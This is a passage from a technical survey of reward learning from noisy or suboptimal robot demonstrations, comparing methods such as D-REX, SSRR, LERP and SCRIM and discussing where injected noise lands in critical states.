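The even steps in the dance reward are typical of the ranking loss, which uses only the order of the trajectories. D-REX labels a run with 1 per cent noise as better than one with 50 per cent, but the label does not record how much better. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay raised this objection in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. Their method, SSRR, estimates the noise-performance curve, which relates the noise level to the average return of the disturbed policy. It then trains a reward to reproduce that curve.

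### Why the middle trajectory lands halfway

Their argument against ranks is a short theorem about three trajectories. Let τ₁ be the worst and τ₃ the best, and hold their learned returns fixed at Ĵ₁ and Ĵ₃. Only the return of the middle trajectory, x, is free. The part of the ranking loss that depends on x is

log(1 + exp(Ĵ₁ − x)) + log(1 + exp(x − Ĵ₃)).

The first term falls as x rises and the second grows. With g(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the slope of the sum is g(x − Ĵ₃) − g(Ĵ₁ − x). It is zero only when x − Ĵ₃ = Ĵ₁ − x, which gives

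x = (Ĵ₁ + Ĵ₃)/2.

Both terms are convex, so this is the only minimum. The calculation doesn't use the noise level. Suppose a clean run has a learned return of 10 and a fully random run has 0. A third run then gets 5, whether its noise level is 0.01 or 0.5. If the correct return at noise level 0.01 is 9.9, a reward that gives the run 9.9 has a loss of 0.64 on the two pairs that include it, while a reward that gives it 5 has a loss of 0.01.

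The theorem has to fix the two outer returns because the ranking loss has no finite minimum without them. Noise labels never contradict one another, so some set of returns orders every pair correctly, and doubling those returns lowers the loss further. Statisticians call this complete separation, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that the best fit then gives every observed outcome a probability of 1, which no finite returns can do. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, states that a finite solution needs a path of wins from every competitor to every other in the graph of wins and losses. A noise ranking fails this condition because no noisier run ever beats a cleaner one. In practice, the spread of the learned returns depends on when training stops and on the limits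 of the network.

With more trajectories, the spacing is still approximately even. If there are five noise levels with the same number of runs at each, every pair of levels is compared, and the outer returns are fixed at 0 and 10, the loss is smallest when the middle three returns are about 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If the noise levels are also evenly spaced, the learned return falls almost in a straight line as noise rises. But levels of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1 would get the same five returns, which is clearly wrong.

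A shared network limits the damage because it assigns rewards to states, and similar runs pass through similar states. The theorem instead treats each return as a number that training can set freely. At ε = 0.01, about 60 per cent of 50-step pieces contain no random action at all, so the network can hardly give them half the return of clean pieces. The theorem therefore describes which way the loss pushes the returns, but how far they move depends on the features available to the network.

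Changing the loss does not supply the missing sizes. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train rewards on human ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, their loss accepts exactly those rewards that keep the classes in order. Narrowing this set requires another assumption, which may exclude the true reward.

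How often people prefer one option to another can sometimes be used to estimate how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows where this fails for language models. Corrections to an obvious spelling mistake and to dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry formula treats them as equally large improvements. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for each improvement. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen payments with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. In a noise ranking, the less noisy run wins every time, so win frequencies give no information about how much better it is.

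### From noisy runs to a reward

SSRR gets its first estimate of the sizes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy and a reward together. As in GAIL, the policy trains against a second network. In AIRL this network, the discriminator, has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)].

Here D is the estimated probability that action a in state s came from a demonstration, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and f is the learned reward. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy's return under f. If the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, D is one half and f(s, a) equals log π(a|s). The reward then measures how typical an action is of the demonstrator, so it is a poor guide to outperforming the demonstrator.

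SSRR next runs the AIRL policy at many noise levels and scores each run by adding up f along it. It fits these scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with four parameters:

S(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀.

The parameter c sets the height of the curve, x₀ the noise level at its midpoint, k its steepness and direction, and y₀ its vertical position. Suppose the fit gives c = 1,000, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = −100. The table compares this curve with the theorem's halfway value, with the clean run and the fully random run as the outer two runs.

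| Noise level ε | Sigmoid | Ranking loss, as the middle of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | (fixed) |
| 0.01 | 848 | 377 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 377 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 377 |
| 1 | −99 | (fixed) |

The first percentage point of noise costs about 5 points of return, while one percentage point near ε = 0.3 costs about 25.

SSRR then trains a new reward network by regression. For each piece of a noisy run, the target total reward is the height of the curve at that run's noise level, and the run's original score is not used again. If ten runs at ε = 0.3 score between 250 and 550, and the curve's height there is 400, the target for all ten is 400. This removes much of the random error in f but also discards real differences between lucky and unlucky runs. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the regressed reward.

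The curve covers only behaviour between random action and the AIRL policy that SSRR starts from. The new reward therefore still has to extrapolate to behaviour better than that policy, as D-REX's reward does.

### Noisy-AIRL

SSRR uses the first reward to score noisy runs, where that reward is least reliable. The discriminator trains on states from the demonstrations and from the AIRL policy, but a robot that takes random actions soon reaches other states. For example, a robot lying on its back may never have appeared in training, so f can have almost any value for that state.

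Chen, Paleja and Gombolay therefore add noise to the policy during adversarial training as well, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. The discriminator now sees the states that disturbed runs reach. The noise creates a mismatch, however, because the formula for D contains the probabilities of the undisturbed policy while the actions come from the disturbed one. An importance weight corrects for this. It divides the action's probability under the undisturbed policy by its probability under the disturbed one:

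w = π(a|s) / [ε·u(a) + (1 − ε)·π(a|s)],

where u(a) is the probability of a under uniform random choice. Take four actions and ε = 0.5, with a policy that chooses its favourite action 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The disturbed policy chooses the favourite 47.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 17.5 per cent. The favourite gets a weight of 1.47 and the others 0.57, which restores the original proportions of 70 and 10 per cent. Weighting each action in this way keeps the unusual states in the training data, which is the reason for adding the noise.

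### Results on three robots and a table-tennis stroke

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay tested SSRR on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. The learned rewards correlated at about 0.95 with the ground-truth reward, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. *Aux-AIRL* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) quotes higher correlations from the same work, with averages of 0.996 (standard deviation 0.004) for SSRR and 0.812 (standard deviation 0.153) for D-REX. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored about 200 per cent above the demonstrations and about 90 per cent above earlier methods.

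The paper gives two different correlations for D-REX on Hopper, 0.797 in the text and −0.023 in the table. The −0.023 is for D-REX in its original form, which uses noisy runs of a cloned policy. The table gives 0.797 for a version that applies D-REX's ranking loss to noisy runs of the AIRL policy. Changing the source of the runs therefore raised the correlation by 0.82. Replacing the ranking loss with a fitted curve could have added at most another 0.20, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. On Hopper, at least, better noisy runs mattered far more than the loss of information that the midpoint theorem describes.

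The policy returns are also optimistic because Chen, Paleja and Gombolay chose the reward using a ground truth that a real user would not have. They trained the policy on whichever reward from five training runs correlated best with the ground truth.

They also taught a physical robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis. The resulting policy returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the user's demonstrations and with 40 per cent more topspin. This is evidence that the method can improve on a person outside a simulator, but the test covered only one short movement, and its goal of hitting harder with more spin is easy to extrapolate.

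### Does the shape of the curve matter?

Cui and colleagues tested which steps SSRR needs. They trained one AIRL reward and policy for each robot, generated one set of noisy runs, and changed only the curve relating performance to noise. They fitted a sigmoid, a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential. On HalfCheetah they also tried four hand-drawn curves, each falling from 1 at ε = 0 to roughly 0 at ε = 1. The table gives average ground-truth returns over three training runs. The demonstrations scored 1,085 on HalfCheetah and 1,130 on Hopper.

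| Curve | Hopper, fitted | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, by hand | Height of the hand-drawn curve at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,917 | 1,149 | 3,376 | 0.15 |
| Straight line | 2,447 | 821 | 4,947 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | 1,630 | 775 | 2,521 | 0.25 |
| Exponential | 2,529 | 476 | 2,046 | 0.08 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the other shapes work about as well as the sigmoid. That conclusion is fair for Hopper, where all four shapes beat the demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, only the fitted sigmoid beat them, and by very little, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the shapes.

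The hand-drawn curves do more to weaken the case for SSRR. They did better than the fitted curves in every row, and the best of them was a straight line that gives 50 per cent noise half the value of a clean run. Such a line is close to what the ranking loss produces when the noise levels are evenly spaced. An accurate noise-performance curve was evidently unnecessary on this robot.

However, some dependence on the noise level was necessary. When Cui and colleagues left out the curve and regressed the new reward directly on the AIRL scores, all three HalfCheetah policies had negative returns and none of the Hopper policies matched the demonstrations. They suggest that SSRR and D-REX both succeed because they force the reward to fall as noise rises. The raw AIRL reward has no such constraint and can extrapolate in any direction.

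Their individual runs also show that a high correlation does not guarantee a good policy. The three sigmoid rewards for HalfCheetah had correlations of 0.971, 0.955 and 0.969 with the ground truth, and the policies trained on them scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699. The reward with the lowest correlation gave the best policy. The correlation is calculated only on recorded runs, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward any states where the learned reward is high, including states where it is wrong.

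Their own method, Aux-AIRL, drops the curve and adds the constraint directly to adversarial training. It picks a threshold ε₀ and adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

(average value of the policy at ε ≥ ε₀) − (average value of the policy at ε < ε₀).

"Value" here means the expected return under the reward being learned, so lowering this loss widens the gap in value between lightly and heavily disturbed versions of the policy. SSRR needs four optimisations, two of which run the robot in its environment, while Aux-AIRL needs one. Aux-AIRL scored 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, against 1,873 and 1,189 for the adversarial method without the extra term, but its Hopper score was below every fitted-curve result in the table.

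Aux-AIRL also distinguishes only noise above the threshold from noise below it, so it discards the information that SSRR set out to use. Cui and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with a conflict between the two parts of the loss. The AIRL part rewards resemblance to the demonstrator, while the new part is meant to help the policy surpass the demonstrator. The goal for both test robots was to run faster, which Cui and colleagues consider easy to extrapolate.

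### The cost of the adversarial step

The adversarial first step is a more practical weakness of SSRR. According to Crowley and colleagues, it takes a lot of computing and tends to do poorly on tasks with high-dimensional inputs, such as Atari games played from the screen. D-REX needs only behavioural cloning for its initial policy, and it has results on seven such games. *Hybrid-AIRL*, by Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, reports that AIRL also had difficulty with two-player poker, where each player's cards are hidden from the other. If the first reward is badly wrong, its errors carry over to the shape and scale of the fitted curve.

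Crowley and colleagues also object to fixing the curve's shape in advance, because the choice can bias the highest and lowest returns the method infers. A sigmoid flattens at both ends and never changes direction, so it cannot represent a task in which moderate noise helps, for example by freeing a robot stuck against a wall. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay later criticised the noisy runs themselves, writing in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) that the damage depends on whether the noise hits vital states and that such runs cover only a limited range of bad behaviour.

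### Weighting the comparisons instead

Another option is to keep D-REX's comparisons and record how strong each preference is. Human labellers can mark a preference as slight or strong. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two ways to include this strength in the Bradley–Terry formula, either by requiring a margin between the two scores or by using a label between 0 and 1. For noisy runs, the difference in noise level can replace the human judgement of strength.

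LERP (learning rewards from suboptimal demonstrations with weighted preference learning) does this without an adversarial step. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, object that SSRR's curve needs refitting for every environment and has no theoretical basis. They assume a demonstrator who acts sensibly but misjudges the reward of each action by a random amount. If these errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, the demonstrator chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best return still obtainable after taking a in state s, and λ is larger for a more accurate demonstrator.

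From this model they derive an upper bound on the difference in value between two noise levels. For ε₁ > ε₂ the bound is proportional to √(log ε₁ − log ε₂). LERP divides the difference between the learned returns by this quantity, so the probability that the less noisy run τ₂ is better becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Ĵ(τ₂) − Ĵ(τ₁)) / √(log ε₁ − log ε₂))).

For noise levels of 0.95 and 0.90, the square root is 0.23, and the returns need to differ by only 0.7 for P to reach 0.95. For levels of 0.95 and 0.05, the square root is 1.72, and the returns need to differ by 5.1. Runs with similar noise can therefore have similar returns with little penalty.

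The weighting partly repairs the midpoint problem. If a run with 1 per cent noise has a return of 10 and a fully random run has a return of 0, the LERP loss puts a run with 2 per cent noise at about 6.5 and a run with 50 per cent noise at about 3.5, while the ordinary loss puts both at 5. But 6.5 is still very low for a run with one extra random action in a hundred. The logarithm makes the step from 1 to 2 per cent as large as the step from 50 to 100 per cent, so LERP also sets the shape of the decline in advance. At ε = 0 the logarithm is infinite, and the formula, read literally, gives pairs with a clean run no influence.

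Another gap in the theory is that its bound may not hold for uniform noise. The modelled demonstrator rarely makes very bad mistakes, because actions with low Q-values have low probability. Uniform noise is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a harmless one.

LERP nonetheless had a higher average return than D-REX in 11 of 12 tasks, including 2,809 against 1,541 on Hopper and 1,107 against 908 on HalfCheetah. The exception was Q*bert, where D-REX scored 27,968 and LERP 9,623. On Ant, LERP's return of 613 was higher than D-REX's 395 but lower than the 697 from plain behavioural cloning. LERP's rewards also ordered unseen pairs of runs correctly 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.9 per cent for D-REX. The gap was larger for the sixth of the pairs with the most similar noise levels, at 82.0 per cent against 76.3.

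Huo and colleagues then tested the rewards on runs by a better-trained agent, which were unlike any of the noisy runs. On HalfCheetah, the correlation with the true return was 0.90 for LERP and 0.79 for D-REX. On Hopper, it was −0.62 for LERP and −0.91 for D-REX, so both rewards tended to score better runs lower, even though both had correlations of about 0.99 on the noisy runs.

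## Which states are disturbed

D-REX, SSRR and LERP all describe a disturbed run by one number, its noise level, but two runs with the same noise level can differ in where the random actions fell. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that stands idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration. At the same noise level, random actions in those two seconds do almost no harm, while the same actions during a manoeuvre can ruin the run.

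### Critical states

A critical state is one where a wrong action greatly lowers the return or makes the task fail. Whether a self-driving car speeds up or slows down a little matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard, but hardly at all on an empty motorway. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed a way to find such states so that people could examine a policy's most important decisions before trusting it.

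Let Q(s, a) again be the best return still obtainable after action a in state s. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the average run over all possible actions and t is a threshold. Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is about to reach the paddle. Moving up wins the point (+1), while staying still or moving down loses it (−1). The average is −0.33, so the gap is 1.33. With the ball at the far end, the three actions might be worth 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88, and the gap is less than 0.01. When Huang and colleagues showed 72 people six Pong positions, the participants agreed that only the two with the ball close to the paddle were critical.

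The average in this formula is also the expected value of a uniformly random action, so the gap is the expected cost of one random action. For a policy that otherwise always acts optimally, noise at level ε has a simple total cost:

expected loss = ε × (sum of the gaps in the states that the noisy run visits).

The idle robot loses nothing because its gaps are close to zero.

Calculating Q requires a reward, which a reward learner does not have. Huang and colleagues' second definition needs only the policy. It counts a state as critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy there, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works if training rewarded the policy for acting as randomly as it could without losing much return. A policy trained for return alone may be nearly deterministic everywhere, which makes every state look critical. Even with the right kind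 of training, Huang and colleagues found the Q-based definition more reliable.

One random action does not always do damage, so Grushin, Woods and colleagues, in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), measured the expected loss from n random actions in a row. They ran an Atari game to a chosen moment, replaced the policy's next n actions with random ones, let the policy resume, and repeated this many times. In Beam Rider, a single random action had very little effect in most situations, but 16 in a row usually did harm.

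D-REX draws its noise independently at each step, so it rarely produces such a long run of random actions. The probability that 16 given steps are all random is about 1 in 65,000 at ε = 0.5 and 1 in 100 at ε = 0.75. The effects of scattered random actions also accumulate, but the policy has time to recover between them.

Grushin and colleagues also point out that criticality, measured in this way, is low when the policy is about to fail anyway. At that point, a random action cannot make the outcome much worse. With a poor clone, some of the noise is therefore added to runs that have already gone wrong.

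### A run with k critical steps

A simple model shows how much the position of the noise can matter. Suppose a run has k critical steps, a random action at any of them makes the run fail, and random actions elsewhere do nothing. The run succeeds only if all k critical steps escape the noise, so the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

| Critical steps k | Failure at ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | Noise level at which half the runs fail |
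|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 14% | 58% | 88% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 40% | 94% | 99.9% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 79% | 99.98% | 100% | 0.02 |

The formula does not include the length of the run. At a noise level where runs of a task with one critical step usually succeed, runs of a task with 30 can fail almost every time. In an Atari game with ten critical steps, 18 per cent of runs would fail at D-REX's lowest noise level, 0.02, and at least 94 per cent would fail at each of the other four, which start at 0.25. Almost all runs at those four levels would be failures, so ranking the levels against one another would add little information about how to succeed.

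The model also predicts a wide spread of returns within one noise level. Suppose a success scores 100, a failure scores 0, and k = 3. At ε = 0.25, 42 per cent of runs succeed, so the average return is 42 and the standard deviation is 49. The standard deviation is 35 at ε = 0.05 and 33 at ε = 0.5. A run of 1,000 steps at ε = 0.25 contains about 250 random actions, give or take 14, whether it succeeds or fails, because the result depends on only three of the steps.

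If an engineer collects equal numbers of runs at these three noise levels, the noise level accounts for only 36 per cent of the variance in return. The other 64 per cent comes from whether the noise hit a critical step. Neither D-REX nor SSRR uses this difference, because both treat all runs at the same noise level alike.

The spread is much smaller if every random action lowers the return slightly. With a loss of 0.1 per random action, the runs at ε = 0.25 lose 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.4. Running robots are probably closer to this case. Crowley and colleagues note that tasks such as HalfCheetah and Hopper repeat the same motion, so a short piece of a run is representative of the whole. Stacking a cube or hanging an object on a hook depends on a few decisive moments, so the noise level is a poorer guide to how well a run went.

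The model simplifies real tasks. In practice, a random action may be correct by chance. With four possible actions and one correct choice, this lowers the failure rate for k = 3 and ε = 0.5 from 88 to 76 per cent. The policy may also recover from a mistake, or fail without any noise.

### Disturbing chosen states and random states

Experiments can test the model's main assumption by disturbing either states that a program has identified as critical or the same number of states chosen at random, and comparing the results.

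*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) chose which states to disturb in Pong by how useful they were for predicting the result of a game. One network learned to predict the result from the game's video frames, and a second learned to give each frame a weight between 0 and 1. The second network was trained to give high weights to only a few frames, which should be enough to predict the result, while the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it. Disturbing the policy's action in the 30 frames with the highest weights reduced its win rate by 78 percentage points, compared with 55 points for 30 random frames.

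The detector did not transfer well to policies outside its training data. The table gives the fall in win rate for these policies, in percentage points.

| How the unseen policy differed | 30 random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| Length of training | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Network architecture | 50 | 40 | 77 |

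A detector trained on one policy did worse than random choice on all three. Liu and colleagues suggest that each policy visits its own range of states, so training on several covers more of them. This matters for noisy negatives because the noise is added to a clone, and the clone makes mistakes that the demonstrator did not. A list of critical moments taken from the demonstrator may therefore not fit the clone.

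In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared disturbing chosen states with disturbing random ones in six simulated tasks. They trained a selector to decide when to replace a fixed policy's action with a random one, so that a limited number of replacements would lower the policy's return as much as possible. The table shows the policy's failure rate without disturbance and the increase, in percentage points, under each kind of disturbance.

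| Task | Failure rate, undisturbed | Rise with random states | Rise with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo-Human | 65% | 3 | 23 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52% | 5 | 27 |
| Kick-and-Defend | 48% | 3 | 35 |
| Motorway merge | 43% | 4 | 29 |
| Motorway exit | 39% | 6 | 31 |
| Motorway cut-in | 41% | 5 | 27 |

In Sumo-Human, where two simulated humanoids try to push each other out of a ring, random actions at random moments raised the failure rate from 65 to 68 per cent. The same number of random actions at critical moments raised it to 88 per cent. Across the six tasks, the average increase was 4 points for random moments and 29 points for critical moments.

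Jiang and colleagues trained the selector to do damage, so its success is unsurprising. Random placement had little effect, evidently because most of the random actions landed in states where they did not matter, as the model with a few critical steps predicts. Random placement did much more harm in Liu and colleagues' Pong experiment, so the advantage of choosing the states varies widely between tasks.

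### SCRIM

The gap between the best and the average action can be small even when a rare action is disastrous. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about a related measure, the variance of the action values, using the example of a driver beside a wall. Most changes of speed or steering have little effect, but a sharp turn hits the wall. Suppose 99 of 100 actions are worth 10 and the sharp turn is worth −90. The average is 9, so the gap is 1, although the worst action is worth 100 less than the best.

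The figure of 1 is right for uniform noise, because such noise produces the sharp turn only once in a hundred times, but it is wrong for a policy with a steady bias towards the wall.

SCRIM (State CRIticality Measure) looks for the worst small error instead. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, designed it to find the moments at which a cloned policy most needs to be accurate. They keep the clone π fixed and let an adversary, a second policy, add a disturbance δ to each of its actions:

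a = π(s) + δ, where every component of δ lies between −b and b.

The bound b limits the disturbance to about the size of the errors a clone might make on its own. The bound is a size, unlike the noise level ε, which is a probability.

Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to make the robot fail, with a reward of −1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it does not. Training also produces a critic Q̄(s, a), which estimates the adversary's return after action a in state s. A value near −1 means the robot will probably succeed, and a value near 0 means it will probably fail.

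The criticality of a demonstrated state s, in which the demonstrator took action a*, is

C(s) = max Q̄(s, a* + δ) − Q̄(s, a*),

with the maximum over all disturbances within the bound. If the demonstrator's action has a value of −0.9 and the worst disturbance raises it to −0.2, the criticality is 0.7. If the worst disturbance raises it only to −0.88, the criticality is 0.02 and the state is forgiving.

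In practice, Ciftci and colleagues use the disturbance that the trained adversary proposes, without searching for the true maximum. The critic's score also includes the effect of the adversary's interference in later steps, so it does not quite measure the harm from a single mistake.

In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score is highest just before the gripper closes on the handle. The gripper hasn't touched the hammer yet, but if it is slightly misaligned, it will drop the hammer. Measures based on the spread of Q-values missed this phase and peaked later, during contact.

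### Weighted imitation in simulation and on a real robot

Ciftci and colleagues used the scores to improve behavioural cloning. Ordinary cloning gives every demonstrated state the same weight, although most of a demonstration consists of easy movements through free space. A theorem supports weighting by criticality. If the value of an action changes smoothly around the demonstrator's choice, and that choice is locally the best, then the learned policy's shortfall is, apart from smaller terms, at most

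1/((1 − γ)b²) × average of C(s) · ‖π(s) − a*‖².

An error of a given size therefore counts in proportion to the criticality of the state where it occurs. The theorem assumes exact values, and Ciftci and colleagues present it as motivation for SCRIM, not as a guarantee.

They compared SCRIM with five other ways of weighting the states. The first, uniform weighting, is ordinary cloning. The next two are simple rules: one favours states where the gripper is close to the object, and the other favours states where the demonstrator's movements are small. The fourth uses the variance of the Q-values, and the fifth uses Huang and colleagues' gap between the best and the average value. The table shows success rates in per cent over 100 runs.

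| Weighting | Stacking cubes | Turning a tap | Inserting a peg | Hammering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Distance to object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small movements | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Variance of Q | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Best minus average Q | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

SCRIM was the only measure that clearly improved the average. It did not help with the peg, apparently because the clone was already about as accurate in critical states as elsewhere. The two simple rules need no reward or success signal, which would make them convenient for a reward learner, but their poor results suggest that they do not identify critical states well.

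The scores also helped to select data. Ordinary cloning on a quarter of the demonstrated states, chosen with SCRIM, succeeded in 54 per cent of runs on average, compared with 47 per cent for a random quarter and 48.5 per cent for the full set. The peg was again the exception, as the success rate fell from 26 per cent with all the data to 13 per cent with the chosen quarter.

Ciftci and colleagues argue that training an adversary is easier than training a policy to correct the clone, because more actions break a task than repair it. They tested this by training a corrective policy with the same number of interactions as the adversary. The corrective policy reached 0 per cent on cubes, against 85 per cent for cloning weighted by SCRIM, 16 against 52 on taps, and 0 against 18 on pegs. It did better only in hammering, with 79 per cent against 74.

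The hardware tests used a real robot arm and a large pretrained vision-language-action model. The adversary trained directly on the arm, with 50 runs for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook.

| Training method | Stacking cubes | Hanging tape |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting, all data | 56% | 56% |
| Corrective policy | 60% | 4% |
| SCRIM weighting, all data | 76% | 88% |
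| Random quarter of the data | 52% | 48% |
| Quarter chosen with SCRIM | 68% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 25 runs. On cubes, successes rose from 14 to 19, which could easily be chance. The rise from 14 to 22 on the tape is stronger evidence. Ciftci and colleagues list as a limitation that letting an adversary make a real robot fail can be costly. They also tried training the adversary in a simulated copy of the cube task. The resulting scores identified the same critical phases, and using them raised the clone's success in simulation from 40 to 66 per cent, but the researchers did not test the improved policy on the real arm.

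### How large the noise should be

The bound b has to suit the task. If random disturbances of size b leave the success rate unchanged, b is probably too small to reveal which states are critical. If they make every run fail, all states look critical. Ciftci and colleagues therefore added uniform random noise of different sizes to the cube-stacking clone's actions at every step. The robot's actions range from −1 to 1, and each figure comes from 50 runs.

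| Size of the noise | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 72% | 64% | 42% | 24% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

Noise of 0.003, or 0.3 per cent of the largest possible action, cut the success rate from 72 to 42 per cent, and noise of 0.02 cut it to zero. D-REX replaces a robot's action only at some steps, but each component of the replacement has an average size of 0.5, which is 25 times as large as 0.02.

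Ciftci and colleagues chose a bound of 0.005 for cubes and taps, 0.002 for pegs and 0.20 for hammering. The hammering task runs in a different simulator, so part of this hundredfold range may reflect how each simulator scales its actions. Even so, using one setting for all four tasks would give useless results in some of them.

In a further experiment, Ciftci and colleagues separated the effect of which steps are disturbed from the effect of the disturbance's direction. They disturbed only a fraction of the steps, with the same limit on the size of the disturbance throughout, and measured the drop in success rate in percentage points.

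| Disturbance | Stacking cubes | Turning a tap | Inserting a peg | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps disturbed | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Adversary at the most critical steps | 13 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Adversary at random steps | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Uniform noise at the most critical steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In all four tasks, the adversary did at least twice as much damage at critical steps as at random ones, though with 100 runs per condition, a difference of a few points may be chance. Uniform noise of the same size did almost no damage, even at the critical steps, because it rarely pushed in the harmful direction.

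This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' result, where random actions at critical states did great damage. The likely explanation is that Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole action, while Ciftci and colleagues shifted it only very slightly. A random replacement at a critical state is usually a mistake whatever its direction, but a tiny shift does damage only if it points in a harmful direction or continues long enough to add up. Noise of 0.005 at every step, for example, cut cube-stacking success from 72 to 24 per cent.

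The scores also depend on thorough training. When the adversary and critic were taken from halfway through training, attacks at the supposedly critical steps lowered performance on cubes, taps and pegs by at most 5 points, no more than attacks at random steps did.

### Making better negative examples

One way to use these findings is to add noise at the steps where a wrong action causes failure. In the model with three critical steps, a single random action at one of them produces a failed run, while uniform noise at ε = 0.25 adds about 250 random actions per run and still leaves 42 per cent of runs successful. The targeted failure also differs from the original mainly in one mistake and its consequences, so the learned reward should be less likely to depend on side effects of the noise, such as jerky movement, instead of the real fault.

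Nobody has yet tested SCRIM in this role. Ciftci and colleagues used it only for imitation, to weight and select good demonstrations. It also requires each run to be labeled as a success or failure. These labels are much less information than a full reward function, but D-REX doesn't need them. Huang and colleagues' entropy measure wouldn't need them either, although a clone's confidence may only show how consistent the demonstrator was.

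Reward learning has used a simpler form of placement. In *ACWM-RM*, Hong, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge whether a generated robot video matches a list of commanded actions. They paired real videos with the recorded actions and with altered versions, and used a ranking loss to train the model to score the recorded actions higher. Some alterations are general numerical errors in movement, rotation or order. Others target particular moments, with a position offset while the robot grasps or places an object, a gripper that opens or closes at the wrong time, or an arm that drifts or freezes in mid-motion.

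These targeted errors make up 92,800 of the 156,300 altered pairs. Video generators trained with this reward followed the commanded actions better than generators trained with other rewards. But those were different kinds of reward, so the comparison does not show how much the targeted errors contributed.

Another approach is to add noise at any point and measure its effect. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) inserted bursts of uniformly random actions into simulated demonstrations, after which the robot either stopped or returned to the expert's path. They calculated progress at each step from the distances between gripper and object and between object and goal, rather than labelling the whole run as worse. A harmless burst therefore reduced measured progress only slightly, while dropping the object reduced it a lot.

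They trained a vision-language model on these videos and on real videos in which they reversed short stretches to imitate lost progress. With this model as the only source of reward, robots learned 24 unseen tasks from scratch. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the progress labels require exact positions from the simulator.

The size of the noise can also be set for each task. Ciftci and colleagues do this with little effort by running the clone at several noise sizes and noting where success begins to fall and where it reaches zero. The same procedure would work for ε in D-REX, with most noise levels placed between those two points. Ciftci and colleagues tested it only for imitation. In the closest test outside imitation, Tang and colleagues tuned the noise strength separately for each robot-hand task, but they were training a critic, not a reward.

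The remaining option is to disturb high-level choices instead of motor commands. A wrong choice such as "retreat" lasts for many steps, so the policy cannot cancel it at the next one. Crowley and colleagues have already used this kind of noise for reward learning in a capture-the-flag game. But they gave their D-REX baseline the same high-level clone and the same noise, so their results do not show whether disturbing high-level choices makes better negatives than disturbing motor commands.

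*CREStE* (2025) applies the idea to a robot that navigates by camera. For each training example, the method creates ten alternative paths, five on either side of the expert's, by shifting three control points along the expert's path and fitting a smooth curve through them. It draws the shifts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on 1 for one side and −1 for the other, so few control points stay close to the original path. A person then picks out bad alternatives. One to five of these per example were enough to significantly improve the learned reward where it had disagreed with the expert. The person can also leave out a detour that is as good as the expert's path, which an automatic label would rank as worse.

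## When a noisier trajectory is not a worse one

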